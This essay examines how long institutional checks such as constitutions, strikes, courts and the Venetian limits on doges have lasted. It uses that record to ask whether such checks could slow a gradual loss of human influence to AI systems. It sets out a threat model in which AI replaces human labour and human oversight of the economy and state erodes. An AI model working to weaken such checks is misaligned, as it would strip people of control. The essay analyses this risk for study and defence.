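# How long institutional checks last, and whether they could slow a gradual loss of human influence to AI systems

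## Why people might lose influence gradually, and what a check is

A check is a rule, right, office or procedure that lets some people block, reverse or punish the decisions of those who hold power. Examples include a court that can strike down a government's decree and a union that can call a strike against an employer. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. For centuries people have built checks on doges, kings, generals and company directors, and the record of how long those checks lasted is much of the evidence on whether similar ones could slow gradual disempowerment.

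In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, publicly denied wanting people to "surrender human free will" to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, used the dispute to distinguish letting machines govern people from letting them do more of the work, analysis and decision-making that people do now. The worry behind gradual disempowerment is that people who keep handing over work will also hand over government without ever deciding to. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, observes that each decision to delegate a task can be rational even as these decisions together leave people with formal authority but without effective control.

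### How institutions could stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the argument as a chain of six claims. They begin by observing that economies and governments serve people tolerably well, and that nothing in their nature guarantees this. They use "alignment" to mean how well a system satisfies what people want. They do not claim that present institutions are just or satisfy everyone.

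Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. A person in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, shippers and baristas all benefit from supplying it. The buyer can pay them mainly because the buyer also does paid work. By the figures they cite, consumer spending makes up around 70% of economic output in the United States, and payment for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. The economy has to serve people because they provide most of the demand and most of the supply.

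Institutions are tied to human interests in two ways. Explicit alignment comes from what people do deliberately to steer an institution, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit alignment comes from the institution's need for human labour and thought. For example, a state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has to school them and keep them reasonably content, whatever the election results. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit alignment does more to keep institutions serving people. Its importance is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a large society without it.

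AI could remove institutions' need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into work that the machines could not do. A system that can replace human thinking almost everywhere can also do the jobs those people would move into. The implicit tie disappears once people are no longer needed, and the explicit controls then weaken. A strike costs an employer little if AI can do the work, and a boycott costs a company little once human customers account for a small share of its sales.

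Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Failures in one part of society spread to others. At the end of this process, people are unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Kulveit and colleagues describe two versions of this ending. In the milder one, people stay prosperous but direct an ever smaller share of the economy. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become hard to afford.

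Competition drives this gradual loss of influence. A firm that keeps strict human oversight falls behind one that does not, and governments face the same pressure from rival governments. This can happen without any AI system disobeying or seeking power, since each may do exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making individual AI systems obedient would not be enough to prevent it.

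The early steps are fairly easy to accept. The argument depends mostly on the third, which assumes both that AI can replace people in nearly every role and that votes, strikes and lawsuits have force because people are useful. The second assumption is at least partly about history. Kulveit and colleagues grant that states have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide while depending completely on their populations. They claim that this dependence still left people some influence, and that regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

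### Taxes, security forces and law

Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways people could lose influence over the state, the simplest of which involves money. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' earnings has a reason to keep them educated and productive, but it would have less reason to do so if it depended on taxing AI profits instead. Rentier states are already in a similar position because they get most of their income from a resource such as oil and little from taxing their people's work.

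Security forces restrain a government in two ways. First, the government cannot badly mistreat the groups that supply its soldiers and police, because those soldiers and police might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Second, individual officers can refuse an order. Automated weapons and surveillance weaken both restraints. They also weaken revolt as a last resort, since a state with good enough surveillance might predict unrest and stop it before it puts any pressure on the rulers.

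In law, the danger is that people lose both their discretion and their ability to understand what is happening. People now write, interpret and enforce the law, using judgement at every stage. If AI systems drafted statutes and decided cases, the law could become so complex that citizens would need an AI system to use it at all. Citizens can question officials and hold them to account, but an automated decision may be too complicated for people to review without relying on more AI.

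The evidence is better for some of these channels than for others. For decades, scholars have studied governments that do not depend on their citizens' taxes, but police forces that cannot refuse an order and statutes that only a machine can read are still conjecture.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the state to look much the same from outside as people lose influence. Elections go on and politicians still make the decisions, but they ask AI systems which law to pass, how to word it and what the existing law is. A check that stays in law but no longer changes many decisions has what can be called formal survival.

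### Why one failure might not correct another

The parts of society restrain one another, which might help people keep their influence. States regulate markets, for example, and public opinion moves governments. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections carry harmful influence as readily as helpful influence. Their example is the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to sway both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

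They add that solving a problem in one place can move it to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone from taxes on AI companies. People then depend on the state for their income, while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. This gives the government more power over its citizens and reduces their leverage, which is the bargaining power people have because a ruler, state or firm needs their work, taxes, soldiers or consent. Similarly, a state that protects people from manipulative AI content gains considerable power over what they read and hear.

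Finally, the same incentives act on the economy, the state and culture at once. Companies resist rules that would cut their profits from AI, states race one another to develop it, and individuals defend the AI companions they have grown attached to. If all three systems are weakening for the same reason, none is well placed to support the others.

This part of the argument shows that correction is not guaranteed, but not that failures spread more often than other institutions contain them. The tobacco example supports both sides, because courts and legislatures did eventually act against the industry. Jedlička (2026) makes a similar objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, saying that the argument includes only feedback that reinforces the risk and leaves out conflict and resistance. Much of that resistance, if it came, would have to work through checks.

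### What "influence" could mean

People can only lose influence they already have, and it is hard to say how much they have now. Suppose most voters in a liberal democracy want a particular company to switch off a data centre. Property rights, court procedure and the legislative timetable stand in their way, and several of these obstacles are themselves checks that protect owners and minorities from majorities. A large and determined majority could probably get a law passed, but slowly. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further, quoting the economic historian Karl Polanyi's judgement that, despite universal suffrage, "American voters were powerless against owners" because the Constitution protected property so strongly.

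"The people" have never had full control, so any loss starts from a share that was already partial and unequal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense is always relative to who holds it and at what level. A country's voters might still choose who sits in parliament but lose control over what parliament can get done. Shareholders might gain from a change that takes away workers' bargaining power.

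Measuring this is harder still. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong effective influence), but a single score doesn't show how that influence is divided among people or which decisions they can still contest. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. They admit that many of these systems have no outside reference point. Labour's share, for instance, measures how much of output goes to workers, not who makes decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) more directly examines patterns of disempowerment in people's real use of AI assistants, but it covers only individuals and their conversations, so it could miss a legislature's loss of control. The practical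 danger is that small losses of control go unnoticed until people have already ceded authority, a concern that *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises about the armed forces.

Checks are easier to observe than influence in general, because vetoes, acquittals and dismissals leave records that historians can count. These counts can mislead, though. A veto that nobody has used for fifty years may no longer work, or it may be so credible that nobody provokes it. Historians can tell which by looking at whether those in power still change their plans to avoid it.

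### The parts of a check

Political scientists have mostly studied checks under the name of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens describes it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The standard example is a minister appearing before a parliamentary committee. O'Donnell (2001), writing about state agencies that oversee other state agencies, adds that the overseeing agencies must have legal authority and also be willing and able to use it in practice, for anything from routine oversight to criminal penalties or impeachment.

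Together, these accounts suggest that a check needs five parts. The *holder* is the person or body entitled to act. The *trigger* is the event that allows or obliges the holder to act, and *information* lets the holder learn of that event in time. The *sanction* is something the holder can do that the other side would rather avoid. Finally, the holder needs a *reason to use the check*, because using it usually has some downside for them.

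A strike has all five parts of a check. The workers are the holder, a pay cut is the trigger, and the payslip supplies the information. The sanction is stopping work, and the workers have a reason to use it because the wages at stake are worth more than the pay they will lose by striking. If the employer can replace every striker with an AI system, the legal right to strike remains, along with the holder, the trigger and the information. But stopping work is no longer a sanction, and the workers soon have no reason to strike.

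Other checks depend less directly on anyone's labour. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists consumer choice, strikes, reputational pressure and litigation as people's checks on companies, and regulation, antitrust enforcement, taxation and control over procurement as the state's. Strikes and consumer choice work because people can withhold their labour or their spending. A lawsuit depends instead on whether officials will enforce a judgment against a powerful defendant, and a plaintiff can win one without being useful to anyone. If enough checks work like lawsuits, they might outlast the need for human work. But officials need their own reasons to enforce a judgment, and those reasons may in turn depend on taxes, votes and public order.

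Speed also matters. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and add that whoever runs the loop must be able to deal with whatever gets in the way, which includes being able to intervene often enough. A committee that meets every three months may have full legal authority over a system that makes thousands of decisions an hour, but it will have very little effect on most of them.

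### How checks change while they stay in force

A check can end without being repealed, and in some political systems repeal is unlikely. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* distinguishes four forms of change, building on earlier work by the political scientists Wolfgang Streeck and Jacob Hacker. The first four examples in the table are Mahoney and Thelen's. The last row adds bypass, which means reaching the same decision by a lawful or tolerated route that avoids the check.

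| Form | What happens to the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace it | Market institutions in China and Cuba slowly overtake state-controlled ones |
| Layering | New rules go on top of it or beside it | European conservatives add voluntary pensions to public schemes they cannot dismantle |
| Drift | The text stays the same while circumstances change around it | Japan's ruling party leaves parliamentary seats where they are as voters move to the cities |
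| Conversion | The text stays the same while people apply it in a new way or to a new end | The YMCA turns from a religious mission to general community work |
| Bypass | The text stays the same while decisions take another route | An official who needs approval for large contracts splits one into several small ones |

In *Drift and conversion*, Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015) call the two processes the "hidden faces" of institutional change. Someone who reads only the text of the law will miss both, and will miss bypass too. Mahoney and Thelen note that people can undermine a rule by exploiting its letter while violating its spirit. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to be more tempted to find a way around a limit on AI the more profit it costs them.

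According to Mahoney and Thelen, the form a change takes depends on how easily defenders of the existing rule can veto it and how much discretion the rule leaves to those who apply it. Weak vetoes allow displacement, or conversion if discretion is wide. Strong vetoes block both and push change towards layering, or towards drift if discretion is wide. A veto can stop an amendment but does little against drift, because someone has to update the rule when circumstances change, and a veto cannot force anyone to do so.

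Making a constitution very hard to amend protects its text, but it may not protect the human decisions written into it from the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe. In their argument, the rights to vote and to strike have less and less effect even though nobody repeals them.

Institutions can also change without decaying. The British House of Lords began to take shape in the thirteenth century, and by the early nineteenth it was a hereditary chamber of aristocrats. The Labour Party was founded in 1900 with a commitment to abolish it, but never did. Successive governments cut its powers, added life peers and removed most of the hereditary ones, and by 2006 the chamber had become a significant defender of civil liberties. Similarly, in 1964 the US Congress created a deliberately weak commission to enforce anti-discrimination law, and officials working with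 civil rights groups and the courts then built one of the world's strongest affirmative action regimes on top of it. That strength came from people with a motive to use the law. Mahoney and Thelen argue more generally that there is "nothing automatic" about an institution's survival, and that those who benefit from it have to keep mobilising support.

### Comparing checks across centuries

Four questions let us compare a Venetian council with a company's board: how long the check lasted, who defended it, what those defenders could withhold from the people they were restraining, and whether it failed by repeal, disuse or circumvention. Measuring how long a check lasted requires two dates, the day it left the law and the last time it changed a decision that mattered, because these can be centuries apart. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2005 book on the political economies of rich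 democracies, Streeck and Thelen complained that scholars in their field tended to understate change, or to treat it as minor adjustment that kept existing systems going. A historian who dates the end of a check only by its repeal makes a related mistake, because the check may have stopped affecting important decisions long before.

The choice of cases can mislead even more. Historians know the Venetian constitution so well partly because it lasted, and few people write books about councils that rulers abolished within a few years. Looking only at famous survivors therefore makes checks seem more durable than they are.

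The effect can be large. In an invented group of a thousand checks, half are sturdy, with a 1% chance of failing in any year, and half are flimsy, with a 5% chance. The average check lasts about 60 years. After a century, around 186 remain, and all but three of those are sturdy. The hazard rate, meaning the chance that a check fails in a given year if it has lasted until then, has fallen from 3% across the whole group to about 1%. It fell because nearly all the flimsy checks had failed, so checks seem to grow safer with age even though none has become stronger. Anyone who studied only the survivors would also conclude that a typical check lasts more than a hundred years.

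Adding failures to the sample helps with that problem, but the sample would still come almost entirely from societies whose rulers needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about implicit alignment, a check that survived for five centuries shows how well checks can last under that condition, but is much weaker evidence of how they would fare without it. The most informative cases are then the ones in which the powerful needed other people least, and there are few of them.

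## National constitutions: how often written limits on power survive

Researchers have a nearly complete list of national constitutions, including those that lasted only a few months, so they can avoid judging only by the famous survivors. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, counted 792 constitutions across all independent states from 1789 to 2006. Governments had replaced 518 of these and formally suspended another 82, which left 192 in force.

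In their data, a constitution ends when a government suspends it or replaces it without following its amendment procedure. A change that follows the procedure counts as an amendment, however large it is. This distinction mostly matches how much the content changes. Across 92 features of the texts, a new constitution has a correlation of 0.53 with the one before it, while an amended constitution has a correlation of 0.98 with its earlier version.

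### Nine years or nineteen

Elkins and colleagues could not simply average the lifespans, because 192 of the constitutions had not ended. A constitution adopted in 1990 and still in place in 2006 had lasted at least sixteen years, but its full lifespan was unknown. Leaving it out or treating sixteen as its final age would make lifespans look too short. Survival analysis deals with this problem, which also arises in medical trials when patients are still alive at the end. For each age, the researcher divides the number of constitutions that ended at that age by the number still being followed up to it. This gives the hazard rate. Multiplying together the chances of surviving each year (one minus the hazard rate) gives the share that survives to any age.

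By this method, about 7% of constitutions end before their second birthday, half end by age 18, and 19% reach age 50. The three scholars later expanded the work into a book, and in its closing chapter they put the predicted life expectancy at 19 years. Thomas Jefferson had proposed that every constitution expire after the same number of years because, by his reading of European mortality tables, most of the adults alive at its adoption would be dead by then.

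Nineteen years is the right figure for the median lifespan of a constitution in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009), since it agrees with the book's own conclusion and is close to the 2007 survival curve. The Cline Center's page for the book gives nineteen, but the same description on the publisher's page gives nine, and Hirschl (2010) repeated the nine in a review, *The Continued Renaissance of Comparative Constitutional Law*. The nine may be a misprint, or it may be left over from a simpler calculation, because Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's 2006 draft of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* gave a median of eight years.

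Estimates from other samples are similar. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that half of democratic constitutions fail within sixteen years. Average lifespans vary widely by region, from about 10 years in Africa and 12 in Latin America to 32 in Western Europe. The average has also fallen over time, from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 years since, and Elkins and colleagues still found a decline after allowing for differences in wealth, ethnic division and political crises.

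### How the risk changes with age

If constitutions failed at the same rate at every age, a median lifespan of 19 years would mean that about 3.6% of them fail each year, about 16% survive for 50 years and 2.6% survive for 100. Elkins and colleagues found that 19% survive for 50 years, which is close to this estimate, so a constant failure rate is a reasonable approximation for the first half-century.

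How the risk of failure changes with a constitution's age is less certain. In the 2007 paper, the risk peaks near age 10 and again near 35, and constitutions seem to become secure only as they approach 50. The 2006 draft had put the peaks in the early forties and at about 140. A passage from the book, quoted in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), describes a single peak at age 15, when about 27 in every 1,000 constitutions fail, and a fall to 20 in 1,000 by age 50. Those rates are too low to fit the book's headline figure, since a risk that never rose above 2.7% a year would give a median lifespan of at least 25 years. In both the 2007 paper and the book, the risk is lower at 50 than at its peak, but the estimates are too unstable to support a more exact claim, such as which age is most dangerous.

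The oldest constitutions have lasted much longer than they would be expected to if the risk of ending were the same every year. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, count 37 constitutions that 18 states wrote between 1789 and 1814. If each had a 3.6% chance of ending every year, about one should have reached 100, and the chance of even one reaching 200 would have been about one in forty. Three reached 100, and two of those, the American and the Norwegian, are still in force after more than 200 years. A few constitutions may have been sturdy from the start, or constitutions may grow stronger with age. There are too few cases to tell these explanations apart.

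### Flexibility, detail and inclusion

Elkins and colleagues trace most failures to a president or other executive who wants to do something the constitution forbids. The executive can give up the plan, get the rule changed by amendment or a favourable court ruling, or discard the whole document. Much depends on whether other people will resist. No outside authority enforces a constitution, so citizens and officials have to do it themselves, and anyone who resists alone is likely to be punished without achieving anything. A written rule makes violations clearer, which gives each person more reason to expect that others will resist too.

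On this account, a constitution should last longer if it can adapt and if many people feel bound to defend it. The evidence for adaptability is stronger. Elkins and colleagues estimated how easy each constitution was to amend from its formal procedure, after allowing for other causes of political change. Constitutions one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for those one standard deviation harder to amend. The yearly risk of failure was about 43% lower where courts could review whether laws were constitutional. A coup more than doubled the risk, and defeat in war raised it by about half.

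They had expected short constitutions to last longer, since a general text is easier to adapt, but found that longer ones were slightly more durable. Ginsburg and Melton suggest that people who can agree on details probably already trust one another, and that detailed promises give powerful groups a stake in keeping the document. Versteeg and Zackin (2016), in *Constitutions Unentrenched*, add that many drafters have deliberately combined detail with frequent revision. A specific text leaves officials and judges less discretion, and regular updates keep it from going out of date.

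The results for inclusion are more mixed. Constitutions ratified by the public or an elected convention lasted longer in democracies but not in autocracies, where a referendum may show little about what people want. Foreign occupation during drafting made no clear difference.

The result for flexibility is also weaker evidence about checks than it looks. Elkins and colleagues count a constitution as surviving if its opponents change it by the proper procedure, so an easy procedure tends to lengthen its life almost by definition. Presidential term limits show why this matters. Getúlio Vargas of Brazil faced a term limit that barred his re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared the constitution void. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia got similar limits lifted by amendment. Elkins and colleagues count the first constitution as having failed and the other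 three as having survived, although all four presidents escaped the check. Mexico's one-term limit, which dates from 1917, is a better example of a check that held.

Hirschl praises the book's work on design but notes that it treats social and political conditions less thoroughly. Those conditions may explain why constitutions with flexible procedures last longer. Countries whose politicians trust one another may choose flexible procedures and also have fewer reasons to replace their constitutions. If so, copying the procedures would not make a constitution last longer.

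### Norway and the United States

Norway's constitution has most of the features that Elkins and colleagues recommend. Local parishes elected representatives to the assembly that wrote it in 1814, and 37 of the 112 members were peasants. At 7,424 words, it was longer than all but three earlier constitutions. Members of one parliament propose an amendment, and two-thirds of a parliament chosen at a later election must approve it. By 2014 Norwegians had made 316 amendments in 67 different years, including ones that extended the vote from property holders and civil servants to all adults and removed religious tests for public office.

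The United States constitution does not fit the theory well. A small group of men wrote it after ignoring their instructions to revise the existing one, and the text is short on detail. An amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Ginsburg and Melton argue that other countries should not copy it just because it survived. They think it lasted because the courts did much of the updating, which courts in most countries are unable or unwilling to do.

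Norway's 1814 constitution has survived through some luck as well as a good amendment rule. In the 1870s and early 1880s the king repeatedly vetoed an amendment that would have made his ministers answerable to parliament, and the constitution did not specify whether he could veto amendments indefinitely. Parliament impeached the ministers for failing to advise against the veto, and the king gave way. In 1940 the German invaders demanded that King Haakon VII recognise a puppet government under Vidkun Quisling. Haakon refused, and told his cabinet that he would give up the throne if they advised him to agree. Ginsburg and Melton think that continuity with 1814 might have ended if he had chosen otherwise.

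### When the text survives but people ignore it

A constitution's lifespan is a poor guide to whether anyone obeys it. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions between 1844 and 2006, and Elkins and colleagues describe its government as authoritarian throughout. In Chile, by contrast, the constitution that Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship introduced in 1980 stayed in force, with large amendments, after the country became a democracy.

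The legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg use the term "sham constitutions" for texts that promise rights the government does not respect. Some dictators instead openly leave rights out of their constitutions, and monarchs and military rulers do so more often than civilian or one-party governments.

The gap between text and practice can also close over time, and practice can protect more rights than the text does. Mexico's 1917 constitution was among the most progressive of its day, but political practice did not begin to match it until the 1940s, and real competition between parties came only with amendments in the 1990s. Norway's constitution listed few rights by modern standards, yet the country topped human rights rankings because ordinary laws, treaties and custom protected rights that the constitution left out. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2016), in *Time and constitutional efficacy*,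 therefore distinguish a provision's effectiveness, which can rise, fall or stay level as it ages, from whether it remains in force.

Some rights seem to affect what governments do more than others. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, Chilton and Versteeg (2016) divided six political rights into two groups. People exercise organisational rights, such as the right to form a union or a political party, through a body that has its own reasons and resources to defend them. Individual rights have no such body behind them. If the government stops one person from travelling, that person may have neither the money nor the support to fight back, and other people can leave the fight to someone else.

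Governments choose which rights to adopt and may choose the ones they already respect, so comparing countries that have a right in their constitution with countries that don't would be misleading. Chilton and Versteeg used a method designed to reduce this bias in the working-paper version of their study. On the blog Summary, Judgment, they report ten statistical models for each right, using different approaches. Adding organisational rights to a constitution was associated with better protection for the organisations concerned, but they found no comparable improvement for the individual rights they studied.

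Chilton and Versteeg think well-organised groups can help defend constitutional limits even under an autocrat whose courts are not independent. Rulers such as Vladimir Putin use constitutions to increase their own powers, so they want to appear to follow them. In a post on Summary, Judgment, Chilton and Versteeg argue that a well-organised group can use this, because such a ruler will find its public complaints harder to ignore. A ruler who no longer cares about appearances has little reason to listen.

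Organisations solve two of the problems that leave a check unused, because they hold the right permanently and have a reason to act on it. They do not always have a sanction, and a union would lose its main one, the strike, if employers no longer needed its members' work. A church or a party can put pressure on a government in other ways, including through its members' votes and by organising protests.

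### How often declining democracies recover

A democracy can fail while its constitution stays in force, so researchers also measure decline directly. They score countries on measures such as how free their elections are, and look for sustained falls. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, cites a 2021 study by Boese and co-authors, which found that only about a fifth of democracies that begin to decline avoid breaking down. Boese and co-authors also found that democracies had become markedly less resilient since the early 1990s, and they counted 36 breakdowns. Von Knebel reports that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023.

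Nord and co-authors (2025) later reached more hopeful results, largely because they count something different. Boese and co-authors ask whether a declining democracy stops short of breakdown. Nord and co-authors ask whether a decline is soon followed by a move back towards democracy, which can happen before or after a breakdown. Suppose an elected president closes parliament, rules as a dictator for four years and then falls, and free elections resume. Boese and co-authors would count this as a breakdown, while Nord and co-authors would count it as a recovery.

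The first figure may also make democracies look weaker than they are. If a court blocks a president's first attempt to postpone an election, the country's score may barely move, and the data may never record a decline. Because the one-in-five figure covers only declines that early resistance failed to stop, it is not the chance that a democracy survives an attack on its checks.

How long a system of checks can last depends a great deal on the chance that people can restore checks that have broken down, though a later recovery may be little comfort to those who live through the breakdown.

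### What repair can do

A hypothetical country has three checks on its government, such as a court, a legislature and a free press. Each has the same 3.6% yearly risk of failing as a constitution with a 19-year median life, and they fail independently. If nobody ever repairs a check, each has about an 84% chance of having failed by year 50, and the chance that all three have failed is about 59% (0.84³).

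Suppose people restore each failed check after five years on average. A check with a median life of 19 years has a mean life of about 27 years, so it would be out of action about 15% of the time. All three checks would be out of action together a little under 0.4% of the time (0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15). This improvement comes entirely from repair, because each check still lasts as long as before.

Having all three checks down even 0.4% of the time can be too much if a ruler needs only one opening. The chance that all three are down together at some point in 50 years is about 9%. Repair also has to be quick, because if it takes 25 years on average, all three are down about 11% of the time in the long run.

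Real checks often violate the assumptions of independence and repair. A coup can close the court, the legislature and the newspapers at once. If such an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is about 40%, far more than the 9% from separate failures. Repair can also fail, because people usually restore one check by using another, as when a court orders an election or a newspaper exposes a judge who takes bribes. If all three are down, nobody may have the means to restore any of them.

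Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, would violate both assumptions. It would weaken many checks at once and leave people who wanted to restore them with less bargaining power.

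## The Venetian Republic: five centuries of limits on an elected ruler

The doge of Venice was a head of state elected for life. Venetian nobles kept doges under written limits for about 600 years, until the republic fell in 1797. That is roughly thirty times the median lifespan of a national constitution.

Early doges had much more freedom. Puga and Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, found that every doge between 810 and 1032 was related to another doge, and that most came from three families. After a revolt in 1032, a silk merchant named Domenico Flabanico took office, and from then on doges could no longer choose their successors and had to consult two judges. In 1172 a crowd killed Doge Vitale Michiel II after his naval expedition against the Byzantine Empire failed. Leading merchant families then created an elected parliament, the Great Council, which chose six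 councillors whom the doge had to consult on every important decision. Puga and Trefler attribute both changes to long-distance trade, which had enriched so many merchants that together they could overrule a doge, though none could have alone.

### An oath rewritten at each vacancy

Every new doge swore an oath, the *promissione ducale*, that set out what he could not do. When a doge died, officials called correctors compared his conduct with his oath and proposed changes for his successor. *Doge* (Da Mosto, 1937) lists many of the limits that built up this way. A doge could not leave Venice without permission, own estates abroad or accept gifts. He could not open state letters or receive official visitors unless his councillors were present. His relatives could not accept gifts or church posts. He still presided over every council and could propose any law there without consulting anyone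 first, so a capable doge could have a good deal of influence.

The doge's printed oath grew from 108 pages in 1595 to 301 in 1789. Not all of the extra pages restrained him, since some clauses dealt with matters such as his wife's clothing.

From 1501, inquisitors also investigated each doge after his death. According to the website History Walks Venice, they went through his papers, and his family had to pay for any irregularities. The risk to his heirs could deter even a doge who felt safe from prosecution while he was alive.

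The vacancy after a doge's death was a good time to add restrictions, because a sitting ruler has a reason to resist them and often the means. Most of the nobles who set the new terms expected to live under the next doge rather than become him. The timing also helped guard against drift, because the correctors reviewed the oath at every vacancy, whether or not anyone had campaigned for a change.

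Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, count 75 doges between 1268 and 1797, so the office fell vacant about every seven years. Electors seem to have preferred older men because the office was for life. *Long Live the King?*, a paper on death as a term limit, points out that a powerful ruler can remove a formal term limit, as several Latin American presidents later did, but cannot avoid old age.

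The nobles also enforced the limits on living doges. In 1355 Marino Faliero, who had taken office the year before, plotted to overthrow the Great Council. The Council of Ten, a small security committee, had him beheaded. Da Mosto calls this the only time a doge rebelled against the laws that restrained him. In 1457 the Ten forced Francesco Foscari to resign after 34 years in office. Lorenzo Celsi, doge in the 1360s, even faced an inquiry for having a little sceptre carried in ceremonies.

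### The election procedure of 1268

The Great Council chose each doge through ten rounds of lotteries and votes. It used this procedure, with minor changes, from 1268 until the end of the republic.

| Round | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lottery among members of the Great Council | 30 men |
| 2 | Lottery among the 30 | 9 men |
| 3 | Vote, with 7 of the 9 approving each name | 40 men |
| 4 | Lottery among the 40 | 12 men |
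| 5 | Vote, with 9 of the 12 approving each name | 25 men |
| 6 | Lottery among the 25 | 9 men |
| 7 | Vote, with 7 of the 9 approving each name | 45 men |
| 8 | Lottery among the 45 | 11 men |
| 9 | Vote, with 9 of the 11 approving each name | 41 men |
| 10 | Vote, with 25 of the 41 approving | The doge |

The opening lotteries made it hard to bribe the right people, since nobody knew in advance who the nine would be. A single draw should have been enough. The computer scientists Mowbray and Gollmann suspect that the Venetians drew twice because it is hard to mix 480 balls properly in an urn and much easier to mix 30.

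The vote in round 3 allowed the nobles' preferences to affect the outcome again. Each name needed seven approvals from the nine electors, so any three could block it, and the majority had to bargain with a sizeable minority. Every vote except the last required three-quarters approval, rounded up. Mowbray and Gollmann show that this threshold prevented two, three or four smaller factions from combining to outvote the largest one.

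Rounds 4 to 9 repeated the pattern. Each lottery could upset a deal that factions had made in the previous vote, so such deals were riskier. But the later rounds could not stop a faction of at least 43 men that had won seven of the nine places in round 2, because it could pack every later group and be certain of winning.

In the final round, an odd number of electors prevented a repeat of 1229, when a group of 40 had tied. The requirement of 25 approvals may have ensured that a doge had at least one vote from outside the 24 families Venetians regarded as the city's founders. Coggins and Perali (1998), in *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, noticed that the requirement also fits a formula from voting theory. Under certain assumptions about voters' preferences, nobody else could have won 25 votes in a head-to-head contest against the winner.

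Mowbray and Gollmann modelled bribery in a large electorate split between two fixed factions. Under simple majority voting, a candidate who buys just over half the voters is certain to win, and one who buys fewer has no chance if everyone else opposes him. Under the Venetian procedure, their formula gives a candidate who buys 30% of the voters about a 19% chance of winning, rising to about 67% if he buys 60% and about 93% if he buys 80%. The procedure therefore made near-certain victory more expensive, but left a candidate who bought only a minority some chance of winning. It also rewarded broad support. If a winning candidate shared a fixed reward among his supporters, each supporter's expected gain was greatest when the faction included about three-quarters of the electorate.

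People were still accused of cheating. In 1423 Foscari went from 17 votes in one ballot to 26 in the next. His opponents claimed that his supporters had first voted for an unpopular decoy to draw others towards Foscari, then switched to him. From 1328 a boy drew the lots. An official prayed at St Mark's and then picked the first boy he saw. Mowbray and Gollmann note that a faction could have trained a boy and placed him where the official would see him first.

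The Venetians kept fixing flaws in the rules. They later voted on all the candidates at once, which made decoys less useful. In 1473 they excluded candidates' relatives from the final 41, and from 1538 the Great Council had to approve each of the 41. According to Molinari (2020), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, the Venetians also isolated voters during the election. In 1676 the Great Council refused to confirm Giovanni Sagredo as doge because of fraud in the voting.

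After 1268, only two of the 75 doges came from the same family as their immediate predecessor, and both were brothers of the man they replaced. Seven of the 43 earlier doges had come from their predecessor's family. The procedure explains only part of this change, because by Mowbray and Gollmann's count direct family succession had already stopped in the eleventh century. The office also stayed within a narrow circle, with 70 of the 75 doges coming from families that already had seats in the Great Council in 1297.

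### Closing the Great Council

That year, the Great Council began to restrict its own membership, a process Venetians called the *Serrata*, or closure. Men who had sat in the previous four years could return with the support of 12 members of a smaller body, the Council of Forty, which older and powerful families controlled. Outsiders faced much greater obstacles. By 1323 membership was hereditary.

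Puga and Trefler argue that established families closed the council because trade was making newcomers rich enough to displace them. To test this, they compiled 8,178 names from membership lists for 1261 to 1296. At the start, 21 families held half the seats. By the end, 47 of the original 162 families had no seats, and 50 new families held 13% of the seats. Many of the newcomers appear in surviving trade contracts. Even the Falier family, which had produced two doges, fell from sixth place to seventeenth by number of seats. After the closure, families left the council at about a ninth of the earlier rate.

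Despite the closure, the council also more than doubled in size, from an average of 415 members to around 950. Puga and Trefler explain this growth as a way to win over potential rebels. Of the 257 families with seats in 1323, 107 had held none just before the closure began. Excluding all of them might have provoked a successful revolt, and admitting them left those still excluded with fewer rich allies.

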